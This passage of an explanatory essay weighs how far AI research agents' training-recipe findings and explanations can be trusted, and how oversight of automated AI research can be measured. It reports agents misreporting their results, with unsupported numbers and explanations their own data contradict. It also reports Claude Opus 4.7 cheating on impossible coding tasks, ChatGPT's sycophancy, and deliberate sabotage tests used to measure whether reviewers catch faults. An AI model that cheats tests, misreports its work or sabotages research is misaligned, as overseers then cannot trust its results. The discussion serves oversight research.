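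Batch size has a more consistent effect. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that, on text, SGD does badly with large batches but approaches Adam, and can beat it, with small ones. This is the opposite of what the noise account predicts, because small batches give noisier gradients. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger batches favoured Adam in every kind of data they tried, although the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD varied widely.

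They also derived a model of the gap between SGD and Adam from theoretical bounds on simplified versions of both. The model allows either optimizer to lead at every batch size, or Adam to overtake SGD as batches grow. It doesn't allow SGD to overtake Adam as batches grow, and none of their experiments showed that. A harder test would be to estimate the model's constants for a new network and predict the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD before training it.

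The noise explanation is also incomplete. *Open Problem* (2026) asks whether anyone can prove that AdamW handles such noise as well as simpler sign-based methods do. If researchers are still arguing about Adam after more than a decade, an agent's explanation after one night of experiments on one small model deserves little confidence.

### Kimi K3 and exact orthogonalization

Agents can at least test their explanations quickly. For example, in Prime Intellect's August speedruns, Kimi K3 tried to make Muon's orthogonalization more exact. It wrote a program to search for Newton-Schulz coefficients that would bring every singular value between 0.02 and 1 as close to 1 as possible after six passes. In the low-precision arithmetic used for training, the new coefficients left those values between 0.984 and 0.996, but the change raised the loss by 0.0021.

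Prime Intellect says in its summary that the run "rejects near-perfect whitening", another name for this kind of orthogonalization. That claim is too strong, because the published code launches the new version only once. If the old result also came from one run, with a different seed, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.0021 or more about one time in four.

The harness fixes the seeds and the agent can't change them, so the two runs may have shared a seed, but Prime Intellect doesn't confirm this. If they did, and their results had a correlation of 0.9, the gap would be about 3.6 standard deviations. That would be hard to attribute to luck, though the result would still come from only one seed.

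GPT-5.6 Sol got a similar result in another run, where adding a sixth pass to the usual five raised the loss by 0.0028. But in its own earlier simulation, the sixth pass also shrank the update, with the typical singular value for tall matrices falling from 0.98 to 0.83. The smaller steps could have raised the loss regardless of how exactness affected it.

In *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?*, Huang (2026) made a more direct comparison on a GPT-2-sized model. With the usual coefficients, going from one pass to four cut the final loss from 3.3729 to 3.2809, so orthogonalization clearly matters up to a point. A fifth pass gave 3.2822, and an exact decomposition gave 3.2809. Two more seeds showed the same general pattern. Beyond about four passes, more exact orthogonalization therefore seems to make little difference in either direction. This makes it more likely that Kimi K3's higher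 loss was mostly luck or came from a side effect.

*A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update* (Shulgin, Laing and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why exact orthogonalization could hurt. It analyzes a simplified Muon on quadratic functions, where each step can be worked out by hand. Exact orthogonalization takes a full-size step in every direction, even one with a tiny singular value, where almost nothing remains to correct, so it can overshoot. Five Newton-Schulz passes multiply a very small singular value by at most about 485, so a value of 0.0001 comes out near 0.05 instead of 1. The step in that direction stays roughly proportional to the singular value, as in gradient descent. In a transformer trained with Muon, about a quarter of the singular values in the attention matrices were small enough for this to matter.

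The arithmetic is evidence against this theory as an explanation for Kimi K3's result. Kimi K3 fitted its new coefficients only to singular values above 0.02. Over six passes, the old coefficients turn a value of 0.001 into about 1.17, and the new ones into about 0.17. The supposedly more exact version therefore amplifies tiny values much less, which should have helped if overshooting was the problem. Low-precision rounding blurs values this small, so the real difference may be smaller.

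Kimi K3's experiment therefore both evened out the larger singular values and weakened the tiny ones. To separate the effects of these changes, someone could fit one set of coefficients that changes only the larger values and another that changes only the tiny ones, then run both sets on the same several seeds, holding the update size constant.

### The SOAP repair

Kimi K3 did better when it tried to explain a failure. In a separate run, its version of the SOAP optimizer brought the loss down only to 4.788, while recipes based on Muon were at about 3.31. That gap is too large to be seed noise.

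SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates and occasionally updates the rotation. Each time it does, it must also convert Adam's running averages to the new coordinates. Kimi K3's code correctly rotated the average gradient, but it wrongly applied the same rotation to the average squared gradient. For example, if the gradient is always (1, 0), the averages of its squares are also (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, the gradient is (0.71, −0.71) and the averages should be (0.5, 0.5). Rotating the old averages instead gives (0.71, −0.71), which is impossible because an average of squares can't be negative.

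Kimi K3 found the fault by building a much simpler problem, in which the optimizer had to recover a known matrix from noisy gradients. After 400 steps, SOAP still had 79% of its starting error, while SGD had less than 1%. SOAP's updates were also almost at right angles to the gradient, with a cosine of 0.015 at step 50. Kimi K3 then kept the rotation for the average gradient but rebuilt the average of the squared gradients from scratch in the new coordinates, which raised the cosine to 0.466. On the real language model, the same repair cut the loss to 3.571.

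The simulation reproduced the fault, and a change aimed at the suspected cause removed it there. The repair then worked on a model that the simulation had not included. The cosine also helps to rule out the rival explanation that the repair merely changed the size of the updates, because a cosine depends only on direction. This explanation is much better than the one for the Newton-Schulz result.

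It accounts for about 82% of the original gap. The repaired SOAP still finished 0.26 behind Muon, and Kimi K3 dropped SOAP without identifying the cause. Both of the best recipes from May use SOAP for some of their matrices, so the remaining problem was probably in Kimi K3's version or its settings rather than in SOAP itself.

### Oversights and bugs

Some gains hardly need a theory because their causes are plain. *Auto-research*, by the blogger adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour session in which Karpathy's agent lowered the validation score (lower is better) by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size. The agent also changed the number of layers to nine and adjusted a constant in the model's encoding of token positions. It also found that one group of weights, the value embeddings, had no regularization (a penalty such as weight decay that discourages overfitting), which people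 had missed during months of tuning the code.

Each of these explanations has a simple test. Halving the batch lets the model make more updates in five minutes, so it should help less in a longer run, which has plenty of updates anyway. If the gain from regularization came from fixing an oversight, it should disappear in any recipe that already regularizes those weights. The agent might also have been lucky. According to adlrocha, some gains from one session did not recur in the next, and Karpathy called them fragile.

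Station, an agent from the company Dualverse AI, found an even plainer problem in the timed nanoGPT speedrun. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that the compiled code had been silently ignoring the window_size setting and that human contributors had missed the bug for months.

A bug is easier to confirm than most other explanations for a gain. A programmer can print the value the program is using, fix the line and see whether the results change. It therefore makes sense to look for a bug or a neglected setting before proposing a new principle of optimization.

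### Can an agent's own reasons be trusted?

POISE, a system from Fudan University, attaches an explanation to each algorithm it finds. In Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, agents running on Gemini 3 Pro searched for better ways to train a language model on mathematics problems. They started from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. With G answers, rewards r and mean reward μ, each answer's learning signal is:

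A = (r − μ) / σ,  σ² = (1/G) Σ(r − μ)²

After 64 candidates, the best one had raised the weighted average score from 47.8 to 52.5. The explanation begins with an earlier version, AV-GRPO, which scored 50.9. It supposedly gives rare correct answers more influence by replacing the measured spread of the rewards with an "analytic" one:

σ² = (1/G) Σr² − μ²

Expanding the square in GRPO's formula gives the new one, so for the same rewards the two differ only in how they avoid dividing by zero. If one answer in eight is correct and gets a reward of 1, that answer's learning signal is 2.65 under both formulas.

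AV-GRPO was built on BN-GRPO, which measured the spread over a whole batch. By changing that, the agent mostly went back to GRPO's scaling, so the gain over GRPO must have come largely from something else, such as AV-GRPO's stricter penalty for badly formatted answers, its lower randomness setting, or luck. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that several changes were made together, and they describe the mechanisms they propose as hypotheses.

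The final version also leaves invalid answers out of the statistics, which may well help. But nearly three quarters of its gain came from a single contest, AIME 2025, where the number of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 to 13 out of 30. The final version was also the best of 64 candidates, so part of the gain is probably luck. A fair test would add the new scaling, the format penalty, the randomness setting and the exclusion of invalid answers to GRPO, separately and in combination, and run each variant with several seeds.

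Explanations can also fail when an agent has the right data. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked agents to find a way to tell muons from electrons by when their light reaches a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent got results that looked right but gave an explanation that its own data contradicted.

Three of the agents measured the share of light that arrived early in each event's total time span. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper first flash. But at 25 metres the two shares were equal. When Eulig counted the light in the first nanosecond of the 10-metre events, the figure was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, so muons had the sharper flash.

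Eulig suggests checking each explanation under one condition that the agent didn't use. For a training change, researchers could write down the result they expect, then do one run with a different batch size or model size. This takes little compute and catches claims that are too general. It won't catch a wrong explanation that happens to predict the right result in both conditions.

Readers also have to check the numbers an agent cites. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that agents wrote about open research problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of 135 on integrity, although a second judge was about twice as lenient on a smaller sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. Searching the files for a number would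 miss most of the unsupported ones, so a reader has to trace each number to the run it is supposed to describe.

Agents also make more ordinary mistakes. In May, Claude told Prime Intellect that Codex had never repeated its results on several seeds during one phase of the experiment. Codex had done so but named the files differently. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists related failures, including mistaking bugs or noise for discoveries and leaving out the ablations that would have exposed the error.

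An agent's explanation for a gain is mainly useful for suggesting the next experiment. It may be correct, and it is often specific enough to test. But a fluent explanation adds almost no evidence that the gain is real.

### Reading the network during training

An agent could also look inside the network before deciding what to change. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from doubleAI, describes an agent that reads a network's internal state during training and inserts small programs, called code layers, where it predicts they will help. To find those places, the agent devised a measure that doubleAI calls the phantom gradient, which is meant to show what the network lacks.

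On a set of classical algorithm problems, an ordinary transformer did well at the input sizes it had trained on but badly at the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. According to doubleAI, code layers raised accuracy at the sizes in between from 33% to 79%. In another test, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as its own agent and raised its accuracy on two mathematics contests from 64% to 71%.

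These are a company's early results about its own system. If the first result is right, the longer training run rules out that the network only needed more training time. But the gain doesn't show that the agent correctly diagnosed what was missing, because an exact program for part of an algorithm might help almost anywhere in the network. A better test would put the same code layers in places where the phantom gradient is low, or in random places. If they helped much less there, the agent's analysis of the network would have predicted where a change works.

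## How much explanation is needed before use

Researchers used batch normalization and Adam for years while explanations of both kept failing tests. A team that refused every unexplained training change would have gone without both. But a good score may not be enough to justify every change, because some mistakes have much worse consequences than others.

Two cases show how much the need for explanation can vary. In the first, a team retrains a small model every week, and an agent proposes raising the learning rate by 20%. A run uses about 1.4 GPU-hours if it takes as much compute as one of Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments. The team can undo the change by editing one number. In the second, a company is about to train its largest model, and an agent proposes a combination of 20 changes that it found on small models.

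*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shows how large such a run can be. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so the run needed roughly 10²⁵ operations. On GPUs that each sustained 400 trillion operations per second, that would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours. Eight repeats would take 54 million, and a leave-one-out ablation with 160 runs more than a billion.

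### The alchemy debate

The dispute is older than research agents. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the Test of Time award for a paper at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said machine learning had become "alchemy", a growing collection of tricks that work well but researchers barely understand. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) points out that alchemists made useful discoveries too, and compares alchemy to cryptography before it had a modern theory.

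Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. LeCun also thought that demanding theory first had already done harm. He wrote that the field largely abandoned neural networks for over ten years because there was no proof that their training would converge, despite good evidence that they worked.

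Rahimi and Recht's *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) narrowed the disagreement by explaining that rigor mostly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, rather than more theorems. They wanted more effort spent on justification without any less invention, and they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. In 2018, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed ablations and basic sanity tests. Rahimi also thought the standard should depend on the use. He said, "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," but not for systems that govern health care.

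One of Rahimi and Recht's examples shows how even a little understanding helps. A change in how some software rounded numbers had broken a training run by turning Adam's constant β₂ from 0.999 into exactly 1. With that value, the running average of squared gradients in Adam's formula stays at zero, and the optimizer divides by zero. Anyone who knows what β₂ does can see that 1 is not a valid value, but nobody could check a constant that an agent had found by trial and error in this way.

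For the weekly learning-rate change, a controlled comparison over several seeds should satisfy both sides. LeCun's historical examples fit the large stack less well. Someone who built a telescope could test it before relying on it, but the company can't test the stack at full size until it has paid for the run.

### The case for relying on tests

The argument for using unexplained changes is that a controlled experiment can show that something works even if nobody knows why. Medicine and engineering have long relied on such evidence, and AI researchers adopted many of their own methods on the same basis. Explanations often turn out to be wrong, so requiring one would delay good changes without reliably stopping bad ones. A training run gives the same result whoever proposed the recipe. On this view, machine-found changes should meet the same standard as human ones, and passing good tests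 should be enough.

Doctors prescribe some drugs before anyone can explain how they work. According to Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt*, chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. The package insert for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, still lists its mechanism as unknown.

But drug companies also test their products on people before selling them. The weekly learning-rate change can meet that standard, because the team can test it on the same model they will use it on. Small-model tests of the 20-part stack are more like experiments on mice. Trials on medium-sized models help, as early trials on a few patients do, but they still leave the stack untested at full size.

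DeepSeek's run shows that companies already use unexplained changes at this scale. The loss kept spiking during training, and going back to an earlier checkpoint fixed each spike without preventing the next. In each layer of the model, a router sends every token to 6 of 384 small networks, called experts. The researchers found that the spikes always came with extreme values in these layers, and that the routing seemed to make them worse. They adopted two remedies:

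- **Anticipatory Routing** chooses the experts using an older copy of the weights, while the current weights do the rest of the work.
- **Clamping** caps certain values inside the experts at 10.

Both helped to keep training stable, and DeepSeek reports no loss of performance, although why they work "remains an open question".

This is good evidence that a company can use a training change without a full theory. It is weaker support for using the 20-part stack, because DeepSeek's researchers knew a lot about the problem they were fixing. They had traced the spikes to particular layers and could watch the extreme values disappear. The software also turned Anticipatory Routing on only after a spike and turned it off again later, so the 20% extra time didn't apply to the whole run. If a stack only lowered the loss on a small model, researchers would have no specific problem like this to monitor.

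Holding AI-found and human-found changes to the same standard is fair if both have passed the same fresh tests. Before then, their reported gains are not equally good evidence, because an agent that tries 700 changes has many more chances of a lucky result than a person who tries three. Unrelated teams have also used methods like Adam for years, unlike a recipe that an agent has just found.

The point about wrong explanations is also only partly convincing. A specific explanation is useful even if it later fails, because the failure gives a warning. If the team believes that the higher learning rate works because its runs are short, it knows to check the setting again if it starts training for longer. Without any explanation, it would have to retest after every change to the recipe, which is easy when a run takes 1.4 GPU-hours but impossible when it takes 6.7 million.

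### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses the term "intellectual debt" for using answers before anyone can explain them. The idea extends technical debt, the future problems caused by quick fixes to software. In 2012, for example, the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its payment software, and millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or make payments. Zittrain thinks taking on intellectual debt is often worthwhile, but that machine learning allows far more of it than before.

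People who favor requiring explanations argue that a company should understand a change before using it in a model that matters. Tests cover only the conditions that someone tried, and the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat. Unexplained changes also accumulate and affect one another, and they may alter properties that nobody measured, including safety.

These worries matter little for the weekly learning rate. The team trains under the conditions it tested, can repeat the run and is adding only one change. If something unexpected happens, it can restore the old value.

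The accumulation problem is much more serious for the stack. Zittrain notes that as drugs with unknown mechanisms multiply, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions grows exponentially. The company doesn't need to test every combination of its 20 changes, since it will use only one, but not understanding them becomes a problem when it designs its next model and has to retune the recipe. If each change had three plausible settings, there would be about 3.5 billion recipes to choose from. If researchers knew that the changes interacted only in ten separate pairs, they could tune each pair on its own, which would take only 90 tests.

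Rahimi and Recht describe a related problem. People adjust their models until the usual optimizer can train them, so a faster optimizer can produce worse test results. Over time, each part of a training recipe may come to depend on the weaknesses of the others.

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how training changes can combine to damage a property that nobody was measuring. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. This update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

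The tests on fixed datasets looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and released the update anyway. It finished the release on a Friday, had seen the problem by Sunday and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

The episode supports the worries about accumulation and unmeasured properties, but it doesn't show that explanations would have solved the problem. OpenAI had a sensible reason for adding user ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Testing the combined changes for sycophancy would probably have helped more than a better account of each one. OpenAI recovered quickly because it had kept the previous model. A company that had put all its compute into one large run might not have an equally good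 model to return to.

Zittrain proposes a balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which ones most need a theory. A machine-invented recipe for a good pizza needs little study, but a system that makes health recommendations deserves more because the stakes are higher. For the stack, the record could list each unexplained setting, the conditions in which it worked and the changes that should trigger a new test.

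### When reviewers can't see the mistake

After its agents beat human researchers on the weak-to-strong task, Anthropic warned that AI research could eventually become an "alien science". People could still interpret what those agents had done, but later ideas might be much harder to verify, or contain errors that people would struggle to notice. Evaluating research could then become a bigger bottleneck than producing ideas. Anthropic recommends using tests that agents can't tamper with and having people inspect the methods as well as the results.

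Since agents' training recipes still mostly combine familiar techniques, the warning is more about future recipes than the 20-part stack.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives reasons to expect such errors even from agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read, and eventually arguments that people can't follow.

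They are equally worried about how to combine evidence from several tests. Suppose each of ten tests has a 20% chance of missing a harmful effect. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is, that chance is at least 5%. An agent that checks its own stack 20 times with the same code and validation text has much less evidence than 20 independent checks would provide.

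Bowkis and colleagues offer arguments more than measurements. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, but they accept that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily. They give no numbers comparing how often reviewers miss agents' mistakes with how often they miss similar mistakes by people.

Their main concern is also alignment research rather than faster training. They call a task crisp if experts agree on how to tell success from failure, and fuzzy otherwise. Capabilities research usually has quick, measurable feedback, so researchers can often correct a mistake in the next experiment. Alignment researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to judge it from indirect evidence.

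Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He separates "number-go-up" work, which has a clear score, from normal science, in which people judge experiments and the predictions of hypotheses. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue because no experiment can settle the question in time.

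The learning-rate change is number-go-up work. The stack raises questions of all three kinds. Its loss on the small model is a score. Whether it will help a much larger model is a scientific prediction, which the full-size run will test. Whether the evidence shows that the resulting model is safe to release is partly a conceptual question, because a low loss doesn't establish safety and there is no agreed measure that does. Carlsmith points out that a company can usually try again after a failed training run but may not get a second chance after trusting a flawed safety argument.

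Reviewers can catch more if they see how an agent got its result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested a language model that looked for three common faults in machine-written research:

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Choosing a flattering measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
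| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |

When the checker had only the paper, it did about as well as a coin toss. Access to logs and code helped a great deal, but the checker was still wrong in 20% to 30% of cases. A company deciding whether to use the stack should therefore ask for the full record of the search, including the failures, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

### Cost, reversibility and distance

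The amount of evidence needed depends partly on what a failure would cost. Let G be the gain if a change works, L the loss if it fails and p the probability that it works. Using the change pays off on average when:

p > L / (L + G)

Suppose the higher learning rate would save 2% of each weekly run for a year, which adds up to about one run, and a failure would waste one run. The team should then use it if it is even slightly more likely to work than to fail.

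If the stack would save 10% of a run of 6.7 million GPU-hours, but a failure would waste the whole run, the company needs to be 91% sure that the stack will work. If it could detect the failure after a tenth of the run and restart with the old recipe, it would need to be only 50% sure. But early detection won't catch every failure, because some recipes look good until the learning rate falls near the end of the run.

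The formula covers only the cost of computing. If the new model might be dangerous in a way that the old one wasn't, saving 10% on training is poor compensation. The probability p is also harder to estimate the further the company moves from the conditions it tested. A reasonable set of standards might be:

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A small model in the tested conditions, where undoing the change is easy | A few paired runs and a check on fresh text |
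| A model about ten times larger, with time to run it again | A tuned comparison at the new size as well |
| A frontier run in which engineers can switch the change off | Tests at several sizes, a prediction for the full run and a limit that triggers a return to the old recipe |
| A frontier run in which they can't, as with a new architecture | All of these except the switch-off limit, plus enough understanding of each part to say why it should work at that size |
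| Release of the finished model | Separate tests of its behaviour and safety, however well its training went |

The learning-rate change fits the first row. Most of the stack may fit the third, and the company could leave out any part that fits only the fourth and has no good explanation. If the remaining gain were a tenth as large, the company would have given up savings equal to 9% of the run's cost to avoid the least certain changes. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely those changes were to fail.

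An explanation matters most when the company can't test the conditions it cares about, but it doesn't have to be complete. DeepSeek's researchers could not fully explain their remedies, but they knew which values to watch and when to intervene.

### Measuring whether oversight keeps pace

Even a sensible standard fails if nobody has time to apply it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants expected human oversight to decline as agents took on more of the work. They thought research would probably produce fewer results that people could readily understand, and that competition would leave less time for review.

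Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 ways to track the automation of AI research and development. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more errors and more work to check. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and can help with reviews.

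Several of the measures would suit training recipes. Companies could survey staff on how far AI influenced major decisions, such as launching a training run, and what checks people made. They could also record how much time researchers spend reviewing AI work, and list what agents may do without human approval. For instance, an agent might be allowed to change the learning rate of a small model but not to add anything to a frontier recipe.

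A more demanding measure is to recheck past AI work and count the defects, grouped by how carefully people reviewed it. For a training change, a defect could mean that the gain disappeared on new random seeds or came from a bug. The counts could mislead, because companies may review their riskiest changes most closely. Carefully reviewed work could then show more defects even if the review prevented many. Randomly assigning changes of similar risk to quick or detailed review would give a fairer comparison.

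No single measure is enough. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI influenced more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common. They suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to release, and that early transparency laws don't focus on this kind of information. They also warn that better data may not settle how fast automation will progress, because experts interpret the same evidence differently.

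If reviewers find fewer defects over time, agents could be making fewer mistakes or reviewers could be missing more. Chan and colleagues also propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and measuring how often the company's checks catch it. A team could similarly plant faulty training changes and measure how many its reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 60% of the planted faults and found 12 real ones, there would be about 20 real faults in total, provided that these were no harder to spot than the planted ones. The total would be higher if agents made mistakes that people wouldn't think to plant.
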